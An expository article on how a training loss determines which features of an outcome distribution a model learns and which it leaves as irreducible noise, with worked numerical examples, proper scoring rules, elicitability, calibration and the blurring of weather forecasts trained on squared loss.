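# How the choice of training loss shapes what a model treats as irreducible uncertainty

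## Loss, prediction and the two kinds of uncertainty

A loss function, or loss, compares a prediction with the actual outcome and gives a single number, which is larger for worse predictions. Engineers build most machine-learning systems, from rain forecasts to chatbots, by adjusting a model until its average loss on past examples is low. Some losses depend on the average of the possible outcomes, some on their probabilities, and some only on their order. Training does not push a model to learn features that make no difference to its loss, and variation the model has not learned to predict looks like noise. Researchers call uncertainty "irreducible" if even the best prediction would leave it in place. How much uncertainty is irreducible, and what it consists of, dep

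ends on the loss.

### From examples to a trained model

In supervised learning, the setting described in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), a model trains on pairs of inputs and outcomes. The input is the information available before the prediction, and the outcome is what then happened. For a rain forecast, the input might be this evening's temperature and air pressure, and the outcome whether it rains tomorrow. For a language model, the input is the text so far, and the outcome is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model as a function that takes a string of tokens and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

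An input seldom determines the outcome. Two evenings can have identical weather readings, yet rain follows only one of them. Each input instead has a conditional distribution, written p(y | x), which gives the probability of each possible outcome y given the input x. Nobody ever observes this distribution, since the weather record contains only rain or no rain, never "30%". *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) treats this as the basic obstacle to defining a correct probability forecast.

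In their example, the prediction is the decision to carry an umbrella or leave it at home. The loss is 0.1 for carrying it on a dry day, 0.9 for being without it on a wet day, and zero in the other two cases. Suppose the chance of rain is 30%. The expected loss is the average of the possible losses, weighted by their probabilities, so it is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for carrying the umbrella and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for leaving it at home.

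Ideally, training would minimise the expected loss over all inputs, but calculating that takes the very distribution nobody can observe. The practical substitute is the average loss over the N recorded pairs,

(1/N) × [ℓ(h(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(h(x_N), y_N)],

where h is the model and ℓ the loss. The substitute is imperfect. As Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out, the model with the lowest average on the sample will normally not be the one with the lowest expected loss.

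Most neural networks reach a low average loss by gradient descent, which adjusts the network's many numbers, called parameters. *Six-hourly Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasts Created from Hourly Probabilities* (Hamill, 2026) describes a small network for rain forecasts with 50,202 parameters. The parameters start at roughly arbitrary values. The training program makes predictions for a batch of examples, computes their average loss, and calculates a slope for each parameter, which is the rate at which that loss would rise or fall if the parameter moved slightly. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats with the next batch. The outcomes affect the parameters only through these slopes. If a change in the predictions would leave the average loss unchanged, the slope in that direction is zero, and the data push the model neither towards the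 change nor away from it.

### Irreducible loss and excess loss

On the day with a 30% chance of rain, the lowest expected loss achievable from that probability alone is 0.07. Even somebody who knows the probability exactly will carry the umbrella and not need it on seven such days out of ten. This 0.07 is the irreducible loss, the expected loss that remains even with the best possible prediction. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected loss of 0.27. The difference of 0.20 is the excess loss, the loss added by a prediction that differs from the best one. Any expected loss is the sum of these two parts.

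Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, make the same division for losses on stated probabilities. They separate the loss that remains even when a forecaster states the true probabilities from the loss caused by stating different ones, which better information could in principle remove. *From Risk to Uncertainty* (2024) calls the irreducible part "Bayes risk", and *DEUP* (2021) calls a model whose loss is at that level a "Bayes predictor".

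Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish two sources of excess loss. The first is that the model family may not contain the best prediction, as when someone fits a straight line to a curved relationship. The second is that the family contains the best prediction, but there are too few examples to find it. More examples of the same kind help only with the second problem, while fixing the first requires a different model family.

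In practice, a measured loss gives only the sum of the two parts. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, checked rain probabilities from the US National Weather Service against what fell. They scored each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. In the cooler half of the year, the average score was 0.090 for forecasts one day ahead and 0.114 for three days ahead. Stating the long-run average chance of rain every day would have scored about 0.17. The forecasters clearly had useful information, but the remaining 0.090 could be mostly chance or mostly imperfect forecasting, and we can't tell which from the score alone. Gopalan and Hu make the general point that a large loss may mean that nature is random or that it follows a pattern too complex for the model, and that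 minimising the loss does not distinguish the two.

### Chance and ignorance

Researchers commonly associate the irreducible part of the loss with aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the outcome and would remain even with more data of the same kind. They associate the excess part with epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned and could be reduced with more data.

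Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare two people. One is about to toss a coin and wonders whether it will land heads or tails. The other speaks no Swahili and wonders whether the word "kichwa" means head or tail. Both may be equally unsure. The second person can settle the question with a dictionary, but the first has no practical way to look up how the coin will land. More tosses would show whether the coin is biased, but not how it will land next time.

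A single forecast can involve both kinds of uncertainty. In an example from Kull and Flach, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote, a forecaster may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may give 20% as a shaky estimate based on little data. The percentage alone doesn't show how well founded it is. Researchers disagree about whether the two kinds can be cleanly separated.

What counts as chance also depends on the input. Hüllermeier and Waegeman draw two groups of points that overlap when described by one measurement and separate completely once a second is added. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) argues that even the odds of dice depend on a model. Höltgen also recalls that Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device in the 1960s to improve on the usual roulette odds, and used it successfully in casinos. The device let them reduce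 some of the uncertainty about where the ball would land, all of which was aleatoric for a player without it.

### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) gives the standard example, in which it rains on 30% of the days when a calibrated forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain. Testing calibration takes many days of forecasts, because the weather on a single day can't confirm or refute a 30% forecast.

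Weather services have tested for decades whether their stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from American programmes that human forecasters could state reliable probabilities. Bickel and colleagues found less favourable results in a much larger study of almost 13 million rain forecasts from the National Weather Service and two private companies, covering two years and 734 stations. For the Weather Service in the warmer months, most of the probabilities failed the test. They also tended to be too low. Three days ahead, the average stated chance of rain was about 16%, but it rained about 22% of the time. The test was strict, however, because with so many forecasts even a small discrepancy counts as a failure, and the calculation treated forecasts as independent,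 which they are not.

Hamill recently compared a neural network with a simple baseline for turning six hourly rain forecasts into one for the whole six hours. The baseline added up the hourly forecasts as though rain in one hour were independent of rain in the next. When the baseline gave a 90% chance of at least 0.25 mm, twelve hours ahead, that much rain fell only about 77% of the time, compared with about 90% of the time when the neural network gave the same forecast.

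Good calibration is no evidence that the uncertainty left in a forecast is irreducible. In a place where it rains on 22% of days, a forecaster who predicts a 22% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help distinguish one day from another. Checking a barometer might remove most of that uncertainty.

### The same weather under two losses

Irreducible uncertainty, when measured by the Bayes risk, depends on the choice of loss, even though the word "irreducible" suggests a property of the world. *From Risk to Uncertainty* lends that reading some support, since it notes that the Bayes risk does not depend on the model's parameters or architecture.

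On both the 30% day and a day with a 60% chance of rain, the best decision is to carry the umbrella, and the irreducible losses are 0.07 and 0.04 respectively. In a guessing game where the player says "rain" or "dry" and a wrong answer has a loss of 1, the best guess is "dry" on the first day and "rain" on the second, with irreducible losses of 0.3 and 0.4. The 30% day is therefore more uncertain than the 60% day under the umbrella loss but less uncertain under the guessing loss, even though the probabilities are the same in both games and both players make the best choice.

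In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) draw the general conclusion that a measure of uncertainty follows from a decision and its loss, so two people with different decisions to make need not use the same measure. One may be right to use variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and the other to use entropy, which reflects how evenly the probability is spread over the outcomes.

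The losses also differ in what information a model needs to reach the irreducible level. In the guessing game, it needs only whether the chance of rain is above or below 50%. For the umbrella, the threshold is 10%. A model could therefore play both games perfectly without being able to distinguish a 60% day from a 90% one. The target of a loss is the feature of the distribution that minimises the expected loss. For some losses, the target is the full set of probabilities. A proper scoring rule is a loss on stated probabilities that is lowest on average when a forecaster states the true ones, and it is strictly proper if no other statement does as well. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (Gruber, 2025) includes cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, among its examples.

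### Three inputs

We can compare losses directly using a small made-up case with three inputs, A, B and C, where each outcome is a number. For example, the inputs could be three weather patterns and the outcomes the millimetres of rain that follow.

| Input | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| A | 0 with probability 0.7, 10 with probability 0.3 |
| B | always 3 |
| C | 0 with probability 0.7, 20 with probability 0.3 |

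The model is trained on a long list of single cases rather than on this table: A was followed by 0, C by 20, B by 3, A by 0 again. We assume that the list is long enough, and the model flexible enough, for it to learn everything that would reduce its loss. There is then no excess loss, and whatever the model still cannot predict will look irreducible.

Which of the three inputs a trained model treats as alike, and which it treats as the most uncertain, depends on its loss, and each of the four losses described here gives a different pair of answers. Common sense would probably group A and C as the same gamble for different stakes, and set B apart because it involves no chance. Squared loss penalises the square of the distance between prediction and outcome. Pinball loss penalises the distance itself, but at different rates for predictions that are too high and too low. Cross-entropy penalises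 giving a low probability to what happened, and a ranking loss penalises putting two items in the wrong order.

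## How a loss decides what to predict and what to leave as noise

If a model predicts a single number f for input A, where the outcome is 0 with probability 0.7 and 10 with probability 0.3, its expected squared loss is

0.7 × f² + 0.3 × (10 − f)² = (f − 3)² + 21.

The best prediction is therefore 3, the mean, and the irreducible loss is 21. Absolute loss is the distance between prediction and outcome. For any f between 0 and 10, its expected value is 0.7 × f + 0.3 × (10 − f) = 3 + 0.4f, so the best prediction changes from 3 to 0, the median.

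### The target of a loss

A loss is consistent for a feature of the distribution, such as the mean, if predicting the true value of that feature always gives the lowest expected loss. It is strictly consistent if every other prediction does worse. A feature is elicitable if some loss is strictly consistent for it, so a model could learn the feature by minimising that loss. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2010) traces the idea to unpublished work by Osband in 1985 and the word "elicitable" to Lambert, Pennock and Shoham in 2008.

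Gneiting also shows that comparing forecasters can mislead when the loss does not match the target. In a simulation of a volatile asset price over 100,000 days, a "statistician" who knows the underlying process forecasts the true mean each day, an "optimist" always forecasts 5, and a "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. The statistician has the lowest average squared loss, 5.07 against 22.73 for the optimist and 7.61 for the pessimist. But the pessimist has a slightly lower average absolute loss than the statistician, 0.96 against 0.97. This happens because the median minimizes expected absolute loss, and the outcomes are so skewed that their median is less than half their mean. A forecaster with the statistician's knowledge who forecasts the median has an average absolute loss of 0.86.

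According to *Multi-Observation Regression* (2018), the target of the loss completely determines what a model learns from enough data, as long as the model family contains a function that gives the right target for every input.

Several losses can share a target. Savage showed in 1971 that, under mild conditions, the losses consistent for the mean are exactly those of the form

φ(y) − φ(f) − φ′(f) × (y − f),

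where φ is a convex function, one whose graph never bends downwards, and φ′ is its slope. Choosing φ(y) = y² gives squared loss. For outcomes that can't be negative, choosing φ(y) = y ln y gives the loss y ln(y/f) − y + f. With either loss, a model learns to predict 3 for A, 3 for B and 6 for C. But the irreducible losses are 21, 0 and 84 under squared loss and about 3.6, 0 and 7.2 under the other. C is four times as uncertain as A by the first measure and only twice as uncertain by the second, although the two models make identical predictions.

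The τ-quantile is the value that the outcome is at or below with probability τ, so the median is the 0.5-quantile. Quantiles have their own family of consistent losses, and pinball loss is the simplest. It equals τ × (y − f) when the outcome y is above the prediction f, and (1 − τ) × (f − y) when it is below. At τ = 0.5, this is half the absolute loss.

### Irreducible loss plus a divergence

For strictly proper losses on stated probabilities, the division into irreducible and excess loss has an exact form with a short derivation. Suppose the outcome is rain or no rain, the true chance of rain is p, and a forecaster states q. The expected loss is L(p, q), and the irreducible loss is H(p) = L(p, p), also called generalised entropy in this setting.

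Now hold the stated q fixed and vary the true p. The forecaster's loss on a wet day and loss on a dry day are then two fixed numbers, and L(p, q) is their average with weights p and 1 − p. Plotted against p, it is a straight line. The line meets the curve H at p = q, where the forecaster happens to be stating the truth, and because the loss is strictly proper, it lies above the curve everywhere else. If the curve is smooth, the line must be its tangent at q:

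L(p, q) = H(q) + H′(q) × (p − q).

Subtracting H(p) from both sides leaves the excess loss. Writing φ for −H, we get

L(p, q) − H(p) = φ(p) − φ(q) − φ′(q) × (p − q).

The right-hand side is a Bregman divergence, the gap at p between a convex curve and its tangent at q. It has the same form as Savage's losses for the mean, and here it is zero only if q = p. So

expected loss = generalised entropy + Bregman divergence.

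*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) states the identity for any number of outcomes, using a gradient instead of the slope.

Under cross-entropy, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, show that the generalised entropy is then the Shannon entropy and the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the chance of rain is 30% and the forecaster says 50%, the expected loss is 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), of which 0.611 is irreducible and 0.082 is excess. If the loss is instead the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, the same forecast has an expected loss of 0.25, of which 0.21 is irreducible and 0.04 is excess.

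Any consistent loss on a single number can also score a whole distribution if we compute the target, such as the mean, from the stated distribution and score only that. Gneiting proves that the resulting loss is always proper, but it need not be strictly proper. For input A, if we apply squared loss to the mean of the stated distribution, "always 3" has an expected loss of 21, the same as the true probabilities. Training with this loss therefore doesn't favour the true distribution over others with the same mean. By contrast, Waghmare and Ziegel show that minimising a strictly proper loss recovers the full conditional distribution for essentially every input, and that in a certain sense no other losses do this.

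All strictly proper losses give the perfect forecast the best expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that they can still rank the same flawed forecasters differently, however much data there is.

The value of the irreducible part also depends on a convention. Alamri and colleagues note that adding to the loss a term that depends only on the outcome changes the entropy but not the excess loss. For example, subtracting y² from squared loss leaves f² − 2fy. A model trained on this has the same slopes as with squared loss and still predicts 3, 3 and 6. But its irreducible losses are −9, −9 and −36, so the gamble A and the certain B have the same irreducible loss. The usual remedy is to require that a confident, correct prediction has a loss of zero.

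For losses on a single number, the formula holds only for some targets. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (Brehmer, 2017) shows that under squared loss, the excess is the squared distance between the prediction and the mean, whatever else the distribution looks like. For the median, the excess also depends on the shape of the distribution. A and C both have a median of 0, so a prediction of 20 is equally far off for both, but its excess under pinball loss at τ = 0.5 is 7 for A and 4 for C. Alamri and colleagues therefore limit the formula to targets whose value for a mixture of distributions is the weighted average of their values for the separate distributions, which is true of means but not of medians.

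### When training stops

So far each input has stood alone, but in training a model adjusts its predictions for many inputs at once. Let f(x) be the current prediction and η(x) a possible adjustment, which may be larger for some inputs than for others. Adding a small multiple ε of η to the predictions changes the expected squared loss by

−2ε × E[(y − f(x)) × η(x)] + ε² × E[η(x)²],

where E stands for the average over all cases. For small ε the first term dominates. If the average product of residual and adjustment is positive, a small step along η lowers the loss, and if it is negative, a small step the other way does. Training can settle only when this average is zero for every adjustment the model is able to make.

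The residual y − f is an example of an identification function, an expression in the prediction and the outcome whose average is zero exactly when the prediction equals the target. Frongillo and Kash (2018), in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, explain that the slope of a smooth loss normally provides one. Each of the main losses has its own:

| Loss | Target | Identification function |
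|---|---|---|
| Squared | mean | y − f |
| Pinball | τ-quantile | 1[y ≤ f] − τ |
| Cross-entropy | probabilities | one-hot label − p |

In the second row, 1[y ≤ f] is 1 if the outcome is at or below the prediction and 0 otherwise. Raising f slightly raises the loss by 1 − τ per unit when the outcome is below the prediction and lowers it by τ per unit when the outcome is above, so the expression is the slope of the pinball loss. It has the same value for an outcome just above the prediction as for one far above it.

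In the third row, p now stands for the model's own list of probabilities, and the one-hot label is a list with 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for all the others. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) covers the case of two outcomes. A network usually computes a score t, which can be any number, and converts it into a probability v = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). If y is the label, 1 or 0, the cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^t) − yt, and its slope with respect to t is v − y. This slope has the opposite sign to the one in the table, but the stopping condition is the same. The difference between label and probability, multiplied by any adjustment to the score, must average to zero.

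Training on squared loss can leave a pattern in the residuals as long as they average to zero for every input. Suppose a model trained this way predicts 3 for inputs A and B and 6 for input C. For A, the residual is −3 with probability 0.7 and +7 with probability 0.3. For C, it is −6 or +14 with the same probabilities, and for B it is always 0. The residuals average to zero for each input, and they still do when multiplied by any function of the input. The residuals for C are twice as large as those for A. This pattern is regular and learnable, but it doesn't affect the gradient of the loss, so the model finishes training without learning it.

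When outcomes pile up on single values, as they do here, the quantile expression may never average to zero, as Dimitriadis, Fissler and Ziegel (2022) note in *Osband's Principle for Identification Functions*. The test is then to find where the average changes sign. For A at τ = 0.5, the average is −0.5 for predictions just below 0 and +0.2 at 0 itself. The loss falls as the prediction increases to 0 and rises after that, so its minimum is at 0.

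What gets left as noise also depends heavily on which adjustments the model can make. Błasiok and colleagues illustrate this with logistic regression, a simple model whose score is a constant plus a multiple of the input. In half of their cases the label is 0 and the input is spread evenly from −3 to 1. In the other half the label is 1 and the input is spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true probability that the label is 1 is therefore zero for inputs below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and one above 1. The best logistic curve smooths over these steps, and for an input of 0.9 it gives a probability of nearly 0.8 where the true probability is 0.5. The residuals have an obvious pattern, but they average to zero, and so does their product with the input. The model therefore can't reduce its loss by changing the constant or the multiple, which are the only adjustments it can make.

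If a model can also make adjustments that depend on its own output, the stopping condition implies calibration. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a forecaster is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its stated probabilities (saying 60% wherever it now says 70%, for instance) would lower a strictly proper loss. They also give a version for nearly calibrated forecasters. To measure miscalibration, they multiply the residual by a bounded function of the stated probability that changes no faster than the probability does, and take the largest average product that any such function gives. For squared loss, the most that similarly gradual relabelling can lower the loss is at least the square of this measure and at most twice the measure. So if such relabelling could lower the loss by no more than 0.0001, the miscalibration is at most 0.01.

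Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, apply this reasoning to language models. If a model gives its favoured answer, in all its possible wordings, a probability of 70% on a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them, reducing that probability to 60% would lower the cross-entropy from 0.696 to 0.673 nats, counting answers only as right or wrong. They argue that pretraining, which fits the model to text, should make this adjustment if the model can easily learn it. They prove the link between calibration and the absence of such easy gains, but they assume, with partial theoretical support, that training finds the gains.

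### Features that no single loss can target

Squared loss does not teach a model the spread of the outcomes, and no other loss has the variance as its target. The proof rests on a condition that Osband found, which Noarov and Roth (2023) give in a few lines in *The Scope of Multicalibration*. Suppose a prediction t is the best one for two different distributions, and we mix them by drawing from the first with probability λ and from the second otherwise. For any prediction, the expected loss on the mixture is λ times its expected loss on the first distribution plus 1 − λ times its expected loss on the second. Since t minimises both parts, it minimises the sum. An elicitable feature that has the same value for two distributions must therefore have that value for every mixture of them, which means that its level sets are convex.

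The variance fails this condition. An outcome that is always 0 and an outcome that is always 10 both have a variance of 0. If some loss had the variance as its target, 0 would be the best prediction for both, and hence for any mixture of the two. But input A is such a mixture, in proportions of 0.7 and 0.3, and its variance is 21.

Noarov and Roth connect this failure to calibration, using an example from Jung and colleagues. Two inputs are equally common, and the outcome is always 0 for one and always 1 for the other. A perfect model therefore predicts a variance of 0 for each input. But the outcomes across all the cases where it predicted 0 have a variance of 0.25. So a perfect model of the variance fails this calibration test, which a perfect model of the mean would pass.

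The way round this is to predict two numbers. Frongillo and Kash describe a loss with one output r₁ for the mean and another, r₂, for the average of y²:

(r₁ − y)² + (r₂ − y²)².

Both targets are means, so both are elicitable, and the variance is r₂ − r₁². For A, the outputs are 3 and 30, so the variance is 30 − 9 = 21. For C, they are 6 and 120, so the variance is 120 − 36 = 84. Frongillo and Kash define the elicitation complexity of a feature as the number of outputs it requires. They prove that the variance requires two, as long as the outputs have identification functions.

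An alternative is to fit a normal distribution with a mean μ and variance σ² that both depend on the input. Its logarithmic loss, which Alamri and colleagues include among their examples, is

(y − μ)²/(2σ²) + ½ ln(2πσ²).

Setting the two slopes to zero gives the true mean and variance, even when the outcomes are far from normally distributed, as they are for input A. For input B, however, the outcome never varies, so the loss falls without limit as σ² approaches zero.

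A single output can be enough to predict the variance if more information is available. Forecasters of financial volatility commonly assume that the mean return is zero. The variance is then the mean of y², so the losses for means apply, as *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) explains. *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (2017) gives a loss that uses two independent outcomes y₁ and y₂ for the same input, (r − ½(y₁ − y₂)²)². For A, the two outcomes differ with probability 0.42, and half their squared difference is then 50, so the best prediction is 0.42 × 50 = 21. Ordinary training data seldom contain two independent outcomes for one input.

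Expected shortfall, a popular measure of financial risk, is another feature that no single loss can target. It is the average outcome in the worst cases, say the worst 5%. Calculating it requires knowing where the worst 5% begin, and this threshold is a quantile. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that a loss can target the quantile and the expected shortfall together, under conditions that risk managers can usually expect to hold.

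Variance is the irreducible loss, or Bayes risk, under squared loss. Noarov and Roth class expected shortfall as a Bayes risk too, paired with a quantile. A model can learn either one, but it has to learn the corresponding prediction alongside it, which is the mean for variance and the quantile for expected shortfall.

The loss from the rain-guessing game targets the mode, the most probable value, when the outcomes are a fixed list of categories. For continuous outcomes, Dearborn and Frongillo (2018), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, report that the mode isn't elicitable even though it has convex level sets, as Heinrich proved in 2014. They add that it can't be calculated from any finite list of features that have identification functions. A common substitute is a loss of 1 when the outcome is further than a small distance ε from the prediction, and 0 otherwise.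 Its target is the midpoint of the interval of width 2ε that is most likely to contain the outcome, and this midpoint approaches the mode as ε shrinks. Heinrich tried this on samples from a distribution with two peaks of unequal height, using six values of ε and 1,000 trials for each. For every ε, the estimate was nearer the higher peak in at most 438 trials.

### A, B and C under five losses

The table below gives the best prediction and the irreducible loss for each of the three inputs. For cross-entropy, each amount of rain is a separate category, and the prediction gives a probability for every category. Zero-one loss is the loss from the guessing game.

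| Loss | Best prediction for A | for B | for C | Irreducible loss for A | for B | for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 3 | 3 | 6 | 21 | 0 | 84 |
| Pinball, τ = 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Pinball, τ = 0.9 | 10 | 3 | 20 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Cross-entropy | 0: 70%, 10: 30% | 3: 100% | 0: 70%, 20: 30% | 0.611 | 0 | 0.611 |
| Zero-one | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

A model trained on squared loss gives the same prediction for A, a gamble, and B, a certainty. A model trained on pinball loss at τ = 0.5 gives different predictions for A and B but the same prediction for A and C, and so does one trained on zero-one loss. The 0.9-quantile happens to differ for all three inputs, but it would not distinguish A from an input whose outcome was always 10.

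Cross-entropy also separates all three, but it treats A and C as equally uncertain. C's outcomes are twice A's, which multiplies the irreducible loss by four under squared loss and by two under pinball loss. The irreducible loss stays the same under cross-entropy and zero-one loss, because neither depends on the distance between outcomes.

Under all five losses, B has no uncertainty and C is at least as uncertain as A, but the losses can rank other inputs differently. A fourth input whose outcome is 0 or 1 with equal probability is far less uncertain than A under squared loss, with an irreducible loss of 0.25 against 21, but more uncertain under cross-entropy, at 0.693 against 0.611.

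## Squared loss: the average is learned and the spread is ignored

For input A, a model trained on squared loss predicts the mean, 3 mm of rain, although 3 mm never falls after A. *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (Berzal, 2025) gives a general proof that the mean is the best prediction under squared loss, whether or not it is a possible outcome. Predicting 0 would be exactly right 70% of the time, but its expected loss is 30, compared with 21 for the mean, because each 10 mm miss has a loss of 100.

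The predictions also vary less than the outcomes. If A, B and C are equally common, the outcomes have a variance of 37, while the best predictions, 3, 3 and 6, have a variance of only 2. The difference, 35, is the average of the three irreducible losses, 21, 0 and 84. For any perfectly trained model, the variance of the outcomes equals the variance of the predictions plus the average irreducible loss. So for outcomes with a given variance, the predictions vary less as the outcomes become harder to predict.

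### How averaging blurs a forecast

When a model predicts a whole map or picture, squared loss adds up the squared errors at every point. Suppose a storm will drop 10 mm of rain on one of ten neighbouring towns, each equally likely, and none on the other nine. A forecast of 10 mm in one town has a loss of 0 if the town is right and 200 if it is wrong, with 100 for the rain it missed and 100 for the rain it put in the wrong place. Its expected loss is 180. A forecast of no rain anywhere has a lower loss, 100, and the best forecast is 1 mm in every town, with a loss of 90. The model therefore predicts drizzle over the whole region, even though only one town will get rain.

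Meteorologists call this the "double penalty" for a misplaced storm. Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMetrics.Weather*, say it causes machine-learned forecasts to lose fine detail and underestimate extreme weather. Pictures blur for the same reason. If a sharp edge could fall at any of ten pixels, the average of the ten possible pictures is a gradual ramp from dark to light.

Under squared loss, it takes a smaller position error to make a small feature worth leaving out of a forecast than a large one. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026) treats a weather feature as a wave of height a. If the forecast has the right wave but shifts it by an angle φ, where 360° is a full wavelength, the average squared error is a² × (1 − cos φ). Leaving the wave out gives an error of a²/2, which is lower once the shift exceeds a sixth of a wavelength.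 That shift is about 1,300 km for a planetary wave 8,000 km long and 33 km for a 200 km wave.

A model can also shrink a feature instead of leaving it out. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, work out by how much. Let the outcome have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and let the forecast have a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ with the outcome. The expected squared loss is

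σ² + 1 − 2σρ,

which is lowest at σ = ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, the best forecast varies half as much as the weather and has a loss of 0.75. A forecast with the same correlation and realistic variation has a loss of 1, which is no better than predicting the long-run average every day.

### Weather models trained on squared loss

GraphCast, a neural network that Google DeepMind released in 2023, predicts the global weather six hours ahead and forecasts further by using its own output as the next input. Subich and colleagues split its maps into waves of different lengths and compared the energy (squared size) of the waves at each length with that in the actual weather. They also tracked a coarser version of GraphCast during training. At wavelengths of about 400 km, its predicted waves soon shrank until their size relative to the real waves matched their correlation with them, as the formula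 requires. The predicted waves then grew part of the way back as the correlation improved.

In the finished model's five-day forecasts, waves about 1,250 km long had lost a quarter of their energy, although the grid points are less than 30 km apart. But temperature near the ground showed very little smoothing. It depends strongly on elevation, which the model receives as an input, so much of its fine detail is predictable.

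Garg and colleagues made a broader comparison in 2026, running ten models from 30 starting dates across all four seasons. They list seven of the ten as trained on squared loss. After one day, the forecasts had nearly the right energy down to wavelengths of about 270 km. They were missing more than half the energy at wavelengths below about 500 km by day 5, and below about 1,300 km by day 15. The day 5 figure is lower than GraphCast's 1,250 km mainly because it marks where forecasts lose half the energy rather than a quarter.

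The three models trained on other losses kept their fine-scale energy. Two of them, FourCastNet 3 and AIFS-ENS, used the CRPS, a loss for ensembles of forecasts, and the third, Atlas, is a diffusion model. This supports the idea that the loss causes the blur, but the models also differ in design and training. Pangu-Weather, one of the seven models, is harder to interpret because the paper describes its fine-scale energy on day 1 as too low in one passage and too high in another.

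Subich and colleagues provide a cleaner test, because they kept GraphCast's design and changed only the loss in a further round of training. For waves of a given length, let p be the size of the predicted waves, q the size of the real ones and c their correlation. The squared loss is then

(p − q)² + 2pq × (1 − c).

Shrinking p lowers the second term, so the model can reduce its loss on unpredictable waves by flattening them. Subich and colleagues replaced pq with the larger of p² and q². Shrinking p below q then no longer lowers the second term, so the loss is lowest at p = q for any correlation.

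The retrained model kept its fine detail, while the same amount of further training on ordinary squared loss left the forecasts blurry. The original and retrained models both placed Hurricane Ian within about 125 km of its true position five days ahead, but the original made the storm unrealistically weak. *FastNet* (2025) describes a similar improvement from changing the loss in another weather model.

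Subich and colleagues summarise the gain as a change in effective resolution from 1,250 km to 160 km, but the two figures measure different faults. The original model begins to lack energy at 1,250 km, while the retrained one begins to have too much at 160 km. By the formula above, a forecast with realistic variation has a higher squared error than a smoothed one with the same correlation, so the usual rankings by squared error favour smoothed forecasts, as Kasteleyn and colleagues point out.

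Many developers train weather models on several forecast steps in a row because this improves scores at longer lead times. The German weather service tested this for AICON, the model it has used operationally since September 2025. *AICON* (2026) reports that training on forecasts of up to 24 hours weakened features smaller than 1,000 km in the test version. More futures are possible at longer lead times, so their average is smoother. The developers therefore trained the operational model only on single three-hour steps.

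Some blur remained even so. In July 2025, AICON's one-day forecasts had about as much energy as those of ICON, the service's physics-based model, at scales above 250 km, but less at finer scales. In April 2026, both models underestimated the strength of Typhoon Sinlaku, AICON more than ICON. The service's forecasters still judged AICON about as good as ICON for everyday use, but found that it tended to underpredict strong winds and other extremes.

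### Predicting a variance as well

A sharper map still doesn't show how uncertain the forecast is, so the model needs a second output for that. Squared loss is equivalent to fitting a normal distribution whose variance is the same for every input, and the natural extension is to let the variance depend on the input too. This gives the Gaussian loss introduced earlier, (y − μ)²/(2σ²) + ½ ln(2πσ²). Its minimum is at the true mean and variance, but a network may have trouble reaching it.

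The trouble comes from the slope of the Gaussian loss with respect to the predicted mean, which is (μ − y)/σ². Under squared loss, the slope is μ − y, apart from a constant factor. The Gaussian loss therefore divides each example's influence on the predicted mean by the variance that the network itself predicts.

Suppose a network has fitted part of a curve well, with typical errors of 0.01, and another part badly, with typical errors of 0.3, and has learned matching variances of 0.0001 and 0.09. Under squared loss, the gradient with respect to the predicted mean is proportional to the error, so it is 30 times as large for a badly fitted example as for a well fitted one. Under the Gaussian loss, the gradient is the error divided by the variance. That is 0.3/0.09, or about 3, for the badly fitted example and 0.01/0.0001 = 100 for the well fitted one, so the well fitted example has a gradient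 30 times as large. Training then concentrates on the part the network already fits, and the network models the rest of the curve as noise, even if it's perfectly regular.

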